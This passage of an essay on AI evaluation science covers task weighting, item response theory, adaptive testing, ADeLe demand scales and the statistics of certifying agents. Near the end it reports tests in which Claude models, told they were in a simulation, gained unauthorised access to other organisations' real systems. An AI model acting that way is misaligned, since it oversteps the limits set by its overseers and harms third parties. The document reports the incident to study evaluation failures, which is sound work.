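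Mistakes in evaluation can also be more serious outside research. A researcher who trusts a misleading ranking may waste some months, but a later benchmark can correct the error, although with neural networks this took the field many years. A hospital may learn that its system was unfit only after patients have been harmed.

Even for ranking, the field's past success is a poor guide to how well it can order models as close as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch's work and GDPx rank those two in opposite orders.

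Bridge inspectors can use an established theory of loads and materials to calculate how much weight a beam will carry. AI evaluators have no comparable theory for calculating, from a model's test results, how often it will fail at a job it has never done. This difference weakens one objection that a sceptic could raise even after accepting the distinction, which is that auditors could check AI products just as inspectors check bridges without being at the centre of physics. The sceptic could still doubt that AI needs a mainstream science of evaluation, because none of the four arguments shows how many researchers the subject needs, and a modest number might be enough.

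## What would a formal theory of evaluation contain?

AI evaluators would need defined quantities before they could calculate as bridge inspectors do. Hernández-Orallo proposed five such quantities in the written version of his 2014 lecture.

- Ω is the set of systems that could take the test. It might contain only language models, or people and robots as well.
- M is the set of tasks.
- p gives the probability of each task. Together, M and p describe the task class.
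- R is the result, a number for how well a system does on a task.
- Φ is the rule for combining the results into one score.

Results vary between attempts, so evaluators use the expected result, E[R], which is the average over many of them. If π stands for a system and μ for a task, average performance is

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) × E[R(π, μ)]

In words, multiply the expected result on each task by the probability of that task, then add up the products for every task in M. Worst-case performance is the lowest expected result on any task:

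Φmin(π, M) = min E[R(π, μ)]

The second formula doesn't contain p, so a task that comes up once a year counts as much as one that comes up every minute.

### How the task mix decides the winner

Suppose model A passes 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while model B passes 85% and 50%. If 80% of the tasks are easy, A's average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average, 80% easy | Average, 50% easy | Worst case |
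|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.675 | 0.50 |

Model A leads on the first mix and model B on the second, although neither model has changed. An average score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing p. Most benchmark makers choose p implicitly by counting every question equally. If they later add hard questions, they change p and may change which model leads.

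Researchers who pick their own test problems also choose p. Hernández-Orallo notes that if they pick problems that suit their method, the average performance they report is closer to the best case.

The results also have to be in comparable units. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the average. That may be correct if both scores are in euros, but otherwise the evaluator has accidentally given the second task far more weight.

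Evaluators can't avoid choosing p by treating all conceivable problems as equally likely. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every rule for predicting the last digit is right half the time, so "repeat the previous digit" does no better than "always say 1". The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this result. Hernández-Orallo disagrees with people who conclude from them that AI research is futile, because real problems don't come from random digits. One method can be better than another because the world has regularities, and p has to reflect them.

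He also advises evaluators not to reveal M or p to the systems' builders, and to keep the problems secret after the test if possible so they can reuse them. Keeping p secret conflicts with the need to state it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the proportions of different kinds of task but not the tasks themselves. Builders could then aim for the published mix, which does no harm if that mix matches the real job.

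### Choosing which tasks to run

M often contains too many tasks to test in full, so evaluators have to take a sample. Hernández-Orallo points out that sampling according to p usually isn't the most efficient method. Evaluators can use p to define the score and choose tasks with different probabilities, as long as they correct for the difference.

Suppose an evaluator can run 100 pass-or-fail tasks and wants to estimate A's average on the job with 80% easy tasks. Drawing the tasks at random gives a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. Running 66 easy and 34 hard tasks, then weighting the two pass rates by 80% and 20%, lowers the standard error to about 2.7 points. A random draw would need about 209 tasks to be as precise. Hard tasks should make up more than 20% of the test because A almost always passes the easy ones, so each easy task adds little information.

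The same idea works for other groupings, such as clusters of similar tasks. Evaluators can test a few tasks from each cluster and weight the results by cluster size. Running the most common tasks first until the money runs out is a bad alternative, because builders can easily predict which tasks those will be.

To sample tasks by difficulty, evaluators need a way to measure it. They can look at how many test takers fail a task, as psychologists usually do, but the result depends on who took the test. They can also use some property of the task itself, such as the complexity of a maze, which requires a theory of what makes tasks hard.

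### From tasks to abilities

The formulas so far are enough for task-oriented evaluation, but ability-oriented evaluation also requires a definition of ability. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving.

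Item response theory, which psychometricians developed in the 1960s, puts test takers and questions on one scale. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed* (2026) notes that it has the same mathematical form as the Elo ratings of chess players, with questions in place of opponents. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers.

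If a question has a = 1.5 and b = 1, a model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, a model with ability 2 has an 82% chance, and a model with ability 0 has an 18% chance. A correct answer is therefore about 4.5 times as likely from the model with ability 2 as from the model with ability 0. If a were 0.5, those two models' chances would be 62% and 38%, so a correct answer would be only 1.6 times as likely from the stronger model and would be much weaker evidence of ability.

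A third parameter can allow for guessing. If the first question has four options and a model that doesn't know the answer picks one at random, the weaker model's chance of answering correctly rises from 18% to about 39%.

Evaluators estimate a, b and θ by running many systems on many questions and calculating which values would make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They can then use the formula to choose questions. The information that a question provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that this is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, 100 such questions give an estimate of θ with a standard error of 0.2. Evaluators would need about 526 questions that the model gets right 95% of the time to be as precise.

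This is the basis of adaptive testing, in which each answer determines what comes next. The method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) starts with an ability estimate in the middle of the scale and updates it after every answer. It picks each question at random from the five most informative ones it hasn't used. After a minimum number of questions, it stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough or when it reaches a maximum number of questions.

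In his survey, Hernández-Orallo complained that no AI benchmark was adaptive, but researchers have since built several adaptive methods. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies one to models still in training. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end, so a fixed selection of questions would have been a poor test for at least part of the run.

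The raw pass rate on an adaptive test can mislead. The test selects questions that a model has an even chance of passing, so a strong model and a weak one may both pass about half. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the pass rate on the selected questions need not be close to the pass rate on the whole benchmark, and reconstructs the whole-benchmark rate from the fitted item response model. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much* (2026) notes that some methods also need well-calibrated data from earlier tests. Evaluators who save money by asking fewer questions must therefore rely more on the assumptions of item response theory.

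### When the test takers are a few related models

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) states two of these assumptions formally. Unidimensionality means a single number is enough to describe a test taker's ability. Local independence means that, for a given ability, the answer to one question does not affect the chance of answering another correctly.

Local independence fails within a test if ten questions concern one passage and a model misreads it. A similar problem arises between models. Suppose 20 models attempt a question and half of them pass. If the models are independent, the standard error of the pass rate is about 11 percentage points. If they are four groups of five near-identical models, it is about 25 points, but an analyst who treats all 20 as independent will still report 11. The similarity between models that may have protected ImageNet from the effects of overuse is therefore a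 problem for item response theory.

Unidimensionality is doubtful too. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, cites three studies that looked for the abilities underlying language models' scores. One found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another found two, and the third found only one. The team attributes the disagreement to narrow sets of benchmarks and to each study testing a different population of models. If every model in a study can read well, reading doesn't explain any of the differences between their scores, so the analysis won't identify it as an ability. The same is true of an ability they all lack. Human populations change slowly enough for psychologists to get consistent results, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

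A question's difficulty may also depend on who is answering. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) describes how to check translated tests by adjusting for some languages being harder overall, then testing whether a particular question still becomes easier or harder in translation. Evaluators could run the same check on families of models. A question that is unusually easy for one company's models, given their general ability, may have been in their training data.

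The method can still be useful despite these doubts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents the framework behind Epoch's index, which gives each model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number. The estimated capabilities of new models rise in a straight line over time, although the method doesn't use dates. Such a regular trend would be surprising if the numbers were meaningless. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the pool, and that one dimension can't explain or predict much. The index may be good enough to track overall progress but still be a poor guide to particular jobs, as it was for Epoch's own work in November 2026.

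*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed* links separate benchmarks for robots that handle objects. It estimates a difficulty for each task rather than for each benchmark, and it adds a term for robots' extra training on a particular benchmark so that the effect of that training isn't mistaken for general ability.

### Difficulty without test takers

Algorithmic information theory, a branch of the theory of computation, offers a way to define difficulty that doesn't depend on the test takers. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print "ab" a thousand times, but for a thousand letters drawn at random, there is usually no program much shorter than the text itself.

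In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo helped create the C-test, in which a computer generates letter series for the test taker to continue. The series "a, d, g, j", which has a difficulty of 9, continues with "m" because each letter is three places after the last. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which has a difficulty of 12, continues with "g" because it alternates between a series that skips every other letter and one that runs backwards through the alphabet. The generator accepts only series with an unambiguous continuation.

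The difficulty values come from a variant of a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable, because a search can rule out programs that run too long. The C-test then combines results from a range of difficulties.

When people took the test, they did worse on series with higher calculated difficulty, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. This was encouraging because the difficulty values did not come from human performance, but it didn't show that the test would measure intelligence in machines.

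In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took twelve IQ tests. It scored 95 or more on nine of them, and 59, 60 and 84 on the others. Its average of about 96 was within the normal human range, but Sanghi and Dowe stressed that the program wasn't intelligent. They had seen the kinds of question beforehand and written a routine for each. The program recognised the type of question and ran the matching routine, an approach Hernández-Orallo calls a "big switch".

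Their result also counts against the C-test, because its series resemble IQ questions. The C-test can still accurately measure how well a system continues letter series. But, as with McCarthy's example of repeating digits, a program's success doesn't show what else it can do. The test's M was too narrow to support a conclusion about general intelligence, and a mathematically exact measure of difficulty can't correct that.

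Legg and Hutter's measure has the widest M that a computer could in principle provide. It covers every computable environment in which an agent can act, observe what happens and receive rewards. In terms of the average formula, the weight of each environment is

p(μ) = 2^(−K(μ))

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment in bits. An environment of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. An agent therefore gains most by doing well in simple environments, but it can't get a very high score with one trick, because there are so many environments. The weights also favour regular environments over random ones, so the no free lunch theorems don't apply.

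The most obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the score. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to run every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Researchers have partly answered this objection by building practical tests from approximations.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. One machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so the complexities calculated on the two machines provably never differ by more than a constant. The constant hardly matters for very complex environments, but it can matter a great deal for simple ones, to which the measure gives most of its weight.

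Suppose there are only two environments, and models A and B score the same in them as they did on easy and hard tasks, 0.95 and 0.30 for A and 0.85 and 0.50 for B. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 5 and 7 bits long. Their weights are therefore 1/32 and 1/128, which normalise to 80% and 20%, and A leads by 0.82 to 0.78. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and B leads by 0.57 to 0.43. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing p, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either machine.

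Hernández-Orallo adds that most environments would not distinguish between agents, because every agent would get the same score or get stuck after a few steps. Later proposals use only environments in which an agent can recover from any mistake. The measure also does not account for how long an agent takes to act.

A program that succeeded in a wide enough range of environments would be general by definition, so the 2003 program is not a counterexample to the ideal measure. But every real test uses a limited selection of environments, and programmers who know what kinds to expect can write another big switch.

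### One test for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo wanted to combine these approaches in what he called universal psychometrics, the measurement of cognitive abilities in any system, including people, animals, machines, groups and mixtures of these. He argued that the boundaries between such systems were already blurring, so AI researchers would need a general method anyway.

In this approach, an ability corresponds to a class of tasks. Merging two classes produces a broader class, which corresponds to a more general ability. General intelligence corresponds to the broadest class, which contains every interactive task with a score. Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation become two ends of one range, and the average formula works at every level.

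A universal test should require no prior knowledge about the test taker and no human intervention, and it should not favour any species or culture. It also has to adapt to the test taker's level and speed, and give a usable score whenever the evaluator stops it. Evaluators may change how they present a task, because a dolphin, for example, can't read instructions, but they must not change its difficulty.

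Researchers gave an early version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards, using a different interface for each. The results were sensible within each group, but the combined results did not show the real difference between people and the algorithm. Hernández-Orallo suggests this was probably because the test was too simplified. It was not adaptive, its patterns were simple, and it had no social behaviour, which is very unlikely to arise in an environment that a computer generates at random.

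He deserves credit for reporting the result, and for holding that no one can validate or refute a supposed intelligence test without a comparison with people or animals. But this standard limits how independent of the test takers a theory can be, because researchers still rely on what they already believe about people to decide whether the test works, even though the mathematics defines difficulty without reference to people. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a more recent proposal for profiling AI systems, also borrows from psychology but concentrates on dispositions, such as how easily a user can talk a system into a false belief.

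### General scales for language models

Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The researchers describe in words what makes a task demanding and have a language model apply the descriptions, instead of trying to derive difficulty from first principles. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026.

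Of the 18 scales, 11 concern general capabilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate number records how hard it is to guess the answer. Each scale has written criteria for levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three examples per level. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

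Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

They then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they grouped the questions by level on that scale, leaving out any that made a higher demand on another scale. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. On knowledge of natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3.

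Its average on the relevant questions is 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and the ability would still be 4.3. This solves the problem of models A and B, because changing p changes the average score but not the ability. It works only if nothing but the proportions of the levels changes. If someone replaced the level 5 questions with others that required more reasoning, the curve could change too.

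An ability estimate doesn't depend on the other models in the study, which is an advantage over item response theory. It also helps explain scores that seem contradictory. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 0 to 2, while OlymMATH's hard questions require about 4 and sometimes 5. Using thresholds they chose themselves, Zhou and colleagues also conclude that none of the 20 benchmarks is both sensitive and specific in measuring what its makers claimed.

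### How well the scales predict

Zhou and colleagues train a simple statistical program on a model's past results to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. The program sees only the question's 18 demand levels and the number for guessing. They judge it by how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

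| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | well below 0.75 |

The fine-tuned language model is a rival predictor that reads the full text of each question. It took 300 hours to train on one specialised chip, compared with four seconds on an ordinary processor for the program that used demand levels. The program was no more accurate on familiar tasks, but it lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Its predicted chances of success differed from the real success rates by an average of about two percentage points on unseen tasks and four on unseen benchmarks.

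A benchmark average can't separate the questions a model will pass from those it will fail, because it gives every question the same chance of success. A predictor with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 can do this partially. Given one question the model will pass and one it will fail, it ranks the wrong one higher a quarter of the time. Such a predictor could help a company decide which of several models should handle a request, but it isn't enough to guarantee that a particular answer will be correct.

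Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This appears to be a misreading of the paper, in which the predictions for GPT-4o score 0.88 on a ranking measure for familiar tasks and 0.85 for unseen ones. Neither score is the percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but score only 0.5 on the ranking measure.

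GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models and also the rater. Its ratings probably don't explain its predictability, because the rival methods, which didn't use those ratings, also predicted it best. Ratings by another company's model, DeepSeek-V3, led to similarly good predictions.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger concern. Zhou and colleagues included only tasks with objective answers that a program could grade, and excluded those that required long answers or had several valid ones. The "unseen" benchmarks had passed the same filter. So the results are good evidence about new exam questions but weak evidence about office work, where there is often no single right answer.

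Taken literally, Zhou and colleagues' explanation of the scale also contradicts their own curves. They describe it as a ratio scale, like length, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, and explain that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. That logarithm is positive when success is more likely than failure, and half of a positive number is still positive. A model that usually succeeds at level 2 would therefore usually succeed at level 4 too, but the curves allow it to usually fail there. This doesn't affect the predictions, because the program that makes them uses only the order of the levels.

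The levels also depend on a rule of thumb that roughly one person in 100 should be able to answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) aims to tie the scales to actual human populations, so that "human-level" would have a definite meaning. This would give the numbers a firmer basis, but they would again depend on a population, this time of people instead of models.

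Even the models of 2024 faced few questions at level 5 or above. To keep the fitted curves from staying too high beyond that level, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the total weight. The highest ability estimates therefore depend partly on this assumption. Testing current models, which are far stronger, would require many harder questions. The ADeLe Team has called for help with new versions.

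Other researchers have already used the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small subsets of questions to stand in for a whole benchmark. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators should also measure propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares models' profiles with the demands of jobs, but warns that the questions include too little long-term planning, tool use, or work with images and sound. The paper also profiles models on their own, while companies increasingly use agents whose memory and tools compensate for a model's weaknesses.

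### What evaluators can derive and what they must assume

| If evaluators assume that | they can derive |
|---|---|
| they know the tasks, how often each occurs, and each system's results in comparable units | every system's average, and the ranking |
| the tested tasks are random draws from the task class | how far the measured average may be from the true one |
| one ability explains the results, and answers are otherwise independent | the chance of success on any question of known difficulty |
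| a particular reference machine is the right one | a weight for every environment, at least approximately |
| the scales capture what makes tasks hard, and new tasks are hard for the same reasons | a forecast for tasks that nobody has tried |

None of the assumptions on the left follows from the mathematics. Evaluators can ensure random draws by how they choose tasks. They can also look for signs that answers aren't independent and test forecasts on held-out tasks. But no test result shows which reference machine is right, or what work a company will have next year.

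Worst-case performance is especially difficult to establish. If a model passes a task 30% of the time, its worst-case pass rate can't be higher than 30%. However many other tasks it passes, it may do worse on an untested one. Evaluators can rule this out only by assuming something about the untested tasks or by inspecting how the system works.

Evaluators who don't know p can still calculate which values of p favor each model. Model A has the higher average when more than two-thirds of the tasks are easy, and B does when fewer are. A buyer who expects between 70% and 90% of the work to be easy can choose A without knowing the exact share. If the share could be anywhere between 50% and 80%, testing the models again on the same tasks won't settle the choice, and the buyer would do better to estimate the share more precisely.

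## How would a theory of evaluation help to certify agents?

Buyers rely on an agent's certification for tasks the agent hasn't done yet, so the assessor is making a forecast. A buyer can't judge that forecast without knowing what the assessor tested and assumed. The quantities in Hernández-Orallo's framework cover most of what a certificate should contain.

### What a certificate has to state

Suppose an online shop wants to buy an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee. A useful certificate might read as follows.

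"Version 3.2 of the agent, with access to the order database and a payment tool limited to €200, makes a wrong decision on fewer than one in 10,000 refund requests of the kind this shop received in 2026. The assessor is 95% confident that this error rate is not exceeded. The certificate expires on 30 June 2027, or as soon as anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools."

Each part prevents a particular misleading claim.

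| If the assessor leaves out | the seller could |
|---|---|
| the version | advertise the result for a cheaper model that nobody tested |
| the tools | test an agent that only recommends refunds, then sell one that pays them |
| the task class | test on simple requests, then sell the agent for disputes over damaged goods |
| the threshold | call the agent "certified" after it got 90% of requests right |
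| the confidence | claim a failure rate of zero after ten trials without a failure |
| the expiry date | keep using the result after the shop's customers and refund rules have changed |

Ten trials without a failure are weaker evidence of reliability than they may look, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

Identifying the version takes more than the model's name. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the prompt's wording, the model's settings and the software around the model are part of what evaluators measure. Two shops could buy the same model, give it different instructions and get different failure rates.

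The threshold also needs a unit, such as failures per action or failures per request. If an agent takes 50 actions to handle a request, and each action goes wrong once in 10,000 times, then about one request in 200 goes wrong. A seller could truthfully advertise the agent as 99.99% reliable per action, but a shop that took this as the rate per request would see about 50 times as many failures as it expected.

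*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) advises policymakers to ask what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. A complete certificate states both the claim and the test, so a buyer can compare them directly instead of having to guess at both from a score.

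### How many trials a failure rate requires

Suppose the agent fails each trial with probability f, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To have 95% confidence in a limit, the assessor finds the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

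The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − f) is very close to −f for small f, so n is about 3/f. After n clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To certify fewer than one failure in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 clean trials.

If the agent fails once, the assessor needs more trials to support the same limit, about 47,400 in total. If it fails twice, the total is about 63,000. The assessor has to decide in advance how many failures to allow, because extending a test whenever it goes badly gives the agent extra chances to pass.

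The number of trials needed also depends on the confidence level. The shop's assessor would need about 46,000 clean trials for 99% confidence, but only about 6,900 for 50%. A seller who writes "statistically tested to one in 10,000" without giving the confidence level could have run less than a quarter of the trials that a buyer might assume.

An agent can meet the requirement and still be likely to fail the test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 requests fails half as often as the certificate allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. Sellers therefore need an agent that is far better than the threshold, or a larger test in which the assessor allows some failures.

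Sellers could also have an agent tested repeatedly. An agent that fails exactly once in 10,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its seller can hire 20 assessors and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 64%. The formula is correct for each individual test, but a buyer who sees only the successful one will be misled. A register of all attempts, including failed ones, would solve this.

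Even with such a register, 95% confidence does not mean that 95% of certified agents meet the requirement. Suppose 100 sellers each submit an agent once. Ninety agents fail once in 10,000 requests, so they just miss the requirement, and ten fail once in 100,000. On average, four or five of the bad agents and seven of the good ones will pass, so more than a third of the certified agents won't meet the requirement. The proportion depends on the mix of agents submitted, which the assessor can't learn from testing one agent.

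Somebody also has to notice the failures. If a person needs ten minutes to check each refund decision, checking 30,000 of them takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. If the checkers miss half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 5,000. A company can use another model to check the decisions, but then the certificate also depends on that model's error rate.

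### Kalra and Paddock's calculation for self-driving cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015.

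This was the best case. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at the same confidence level. If the cars were only 5% better, it would need 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

Common failures require much less test driving. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate, and the same 100 cars could drive them in two months. The required distance is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so safer cars need more test miles to show how safe they are.

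The human performance that an agent is compared with can also change over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that matched human drivers when its test began might be worse than they were by the end. An agent certified by comparison with human staff could likewise fall behind them if they improve or start using AI themselves.

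Assessors of software agents can run thousands of copies at once, so the shop's assessor could finish 30,000 trials in a day. But if a program plays the customer, the trials may leave out whatever makes real customers difficult. Kalra and Paddock's calculation doesn't have this problem, because its cars are driven on real roads. For agents, the main obstacle is usually making the trials realistic and checking the results, rather than the time the trials take.

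Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would have to supplement road tests with simulations, accelerated tests and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. They wanted regulators to plan from the start to collect new evidence, review it on a schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly. Under the same approach, an agent's certificate would expire after a set period and require failures to be reported.

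### Getting by with fewer trials

The shop's assessor may need fewer than 30,000 trials if they test mainly hard requests. Suppose 5% of requests are hard, and the agent never fails on the others. It will meet the overall limit of one failure in 10,000 if it fails on fewer than one hard request in 500. The assessor can establish this with about 1,500 hard trials without a failure, a twentieth of the original number.

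The method reduces the number of trials only if the assumption about easy requests holds. If the agent fails on easy requests at most a tenth as often as on hard ones, the assessor needs about 4,300 trials on hard requests without a failure. But if it fails on one easy request in 5,000, those failures alone put its failure rate at nearly twice the limit, and trials on hard requests won't reveal them, however many the assessor runs. To check the assumption by testing, the assessor would have to run tens of thousands of easy requests, which the method was meant to avoid.

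Measures of difficulty such as the ADeLe scales could help identify the hard requests, but only if they correctly predict which tasks are hard for the agent. Evaluators have mostly tested these measures on questions that models fail often enough to fit a curve. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests may do so for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as a customer's surname matching a database command.

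The assessor could also use earlier evidence. Suppose the previous version of the agent completed 30,000 trials without a failure, and the assessor counts each as a third of a new trial. Together they are worth 10,000 new trials, so the new version needs only 20,000 more. This is reasonable if the new version resembles the old one in whatever causes failures. The fraction of one third is the assessor's judgment rather than a mathematical result, so the assessor should state it on the certificate, where a buyer can see it and disagree.

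METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, relied on earlier evidence when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It wanted to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, particularly in automating AI research. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that the tasks could not establish such a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the trend of earlier models.

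Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. An argument from trends would then fail, because assessors could not foresee the sudden change from earlier models, which are useful evidence only about gradual change.

### What breaks the calculation

Kalra and Paddock's formula works for failures that occur at a constant rate under stable conditions. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), summarising a workshop at the Brookings Institution, conclude that many existing methods are a poor fit for agents, which act over time, interact with people and pursue open-ended goals. An assessor can run 30,000 trials on such an agent without seeing a failure and still badly misestimate its failure rate.

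One reason is that the trials may not be independent. Suppose the assessor writes 300 refund requests and creates 100 versions of each by changing the names and prices. If the agent either handles all versions of a request correctly or none of them, the assessor has only 300 independent trials. The limit is then about one failure in 100, not one in 10,000. If the agent remembers earlier cases, a mistake in one trial can also affect all the trials that follow. If the assessor runs every trial in June, none of them will reveal a fault that appears only when an order and its refund fall in different years.

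Conditions of use can also change. Suppose 1% of requests are unusual, and the agent fails on one unusual request in 200 and one ordinary request in 50,000. Overall, it fails on about one request in 14,000, which meets the requirement. If unusual requests rise to 10% after Christmas, it fails on about one in 1,900, although the agent hasn't changed. Weidinger and colleagues warn that benchmarks and audits can't guarantee how a system will perform in other domains or for other groups of users. The shop could use the certificate more safely if it also measured the share of unusual requests and stopped relying on the certificate when that share rose.

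Sometimes the stated conditions are wrong from the beginning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the open internet. A certificate based on these tests would have wrongly stated that the models were tested in a simulation without internet access.

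The same case shows how hard it can be to find failures afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. An assessor who had counted failures before August would therefore have counted too few. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

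Updates cause a simpler problem. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. If the seller updates the agent every month and the assessor gives old trials no weight, certification requires 360,000 clean trials a year. If the assessor gives them full weight, the seller can change the agent completely without another test. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that effective AI governance should rest on ongoing evaluation instead of isolated assessments. If an agent changes often, the shop could have people check a random sample of the agent's decisions, so that evidence about the current version accumulates while the agent is working.

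Deliberate attack is more serious because attackers don't choose requests at random. Suppose a thief invents variations on a refund request, and each has one chance in 10,000 of making the agent pay wrongly. After 10,000 attempts, the thief has about a 63% chance of having found one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. The failure rate among honest customers is still one in 10,000, but the shop can no longer use that rate to estimate its losses.

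When an agent faces attackers, the relevant measure is closer to its worst-case performance, which no number of random trials can establish. An assessor can instead hire people to attack the agent and report how many there were, how long they had, what they knew about it and whether they succeeded. This gives some idea of how much effort an attack requires, but not the probability that the next attacker will fail, because that attacker may be more skilled or know a trick invented after the test.

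Agents can also fail together even when each works correctly alone. Suppose two booksellers use pricing agents. One always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other always charges 27% more. Each agent follows its instructions in tests against a rival with a fixed price. But when they respond to each other, every round of changes multiplies the price by about 1.26, and after 20 rounds a €20 book costs nearly €2,000.

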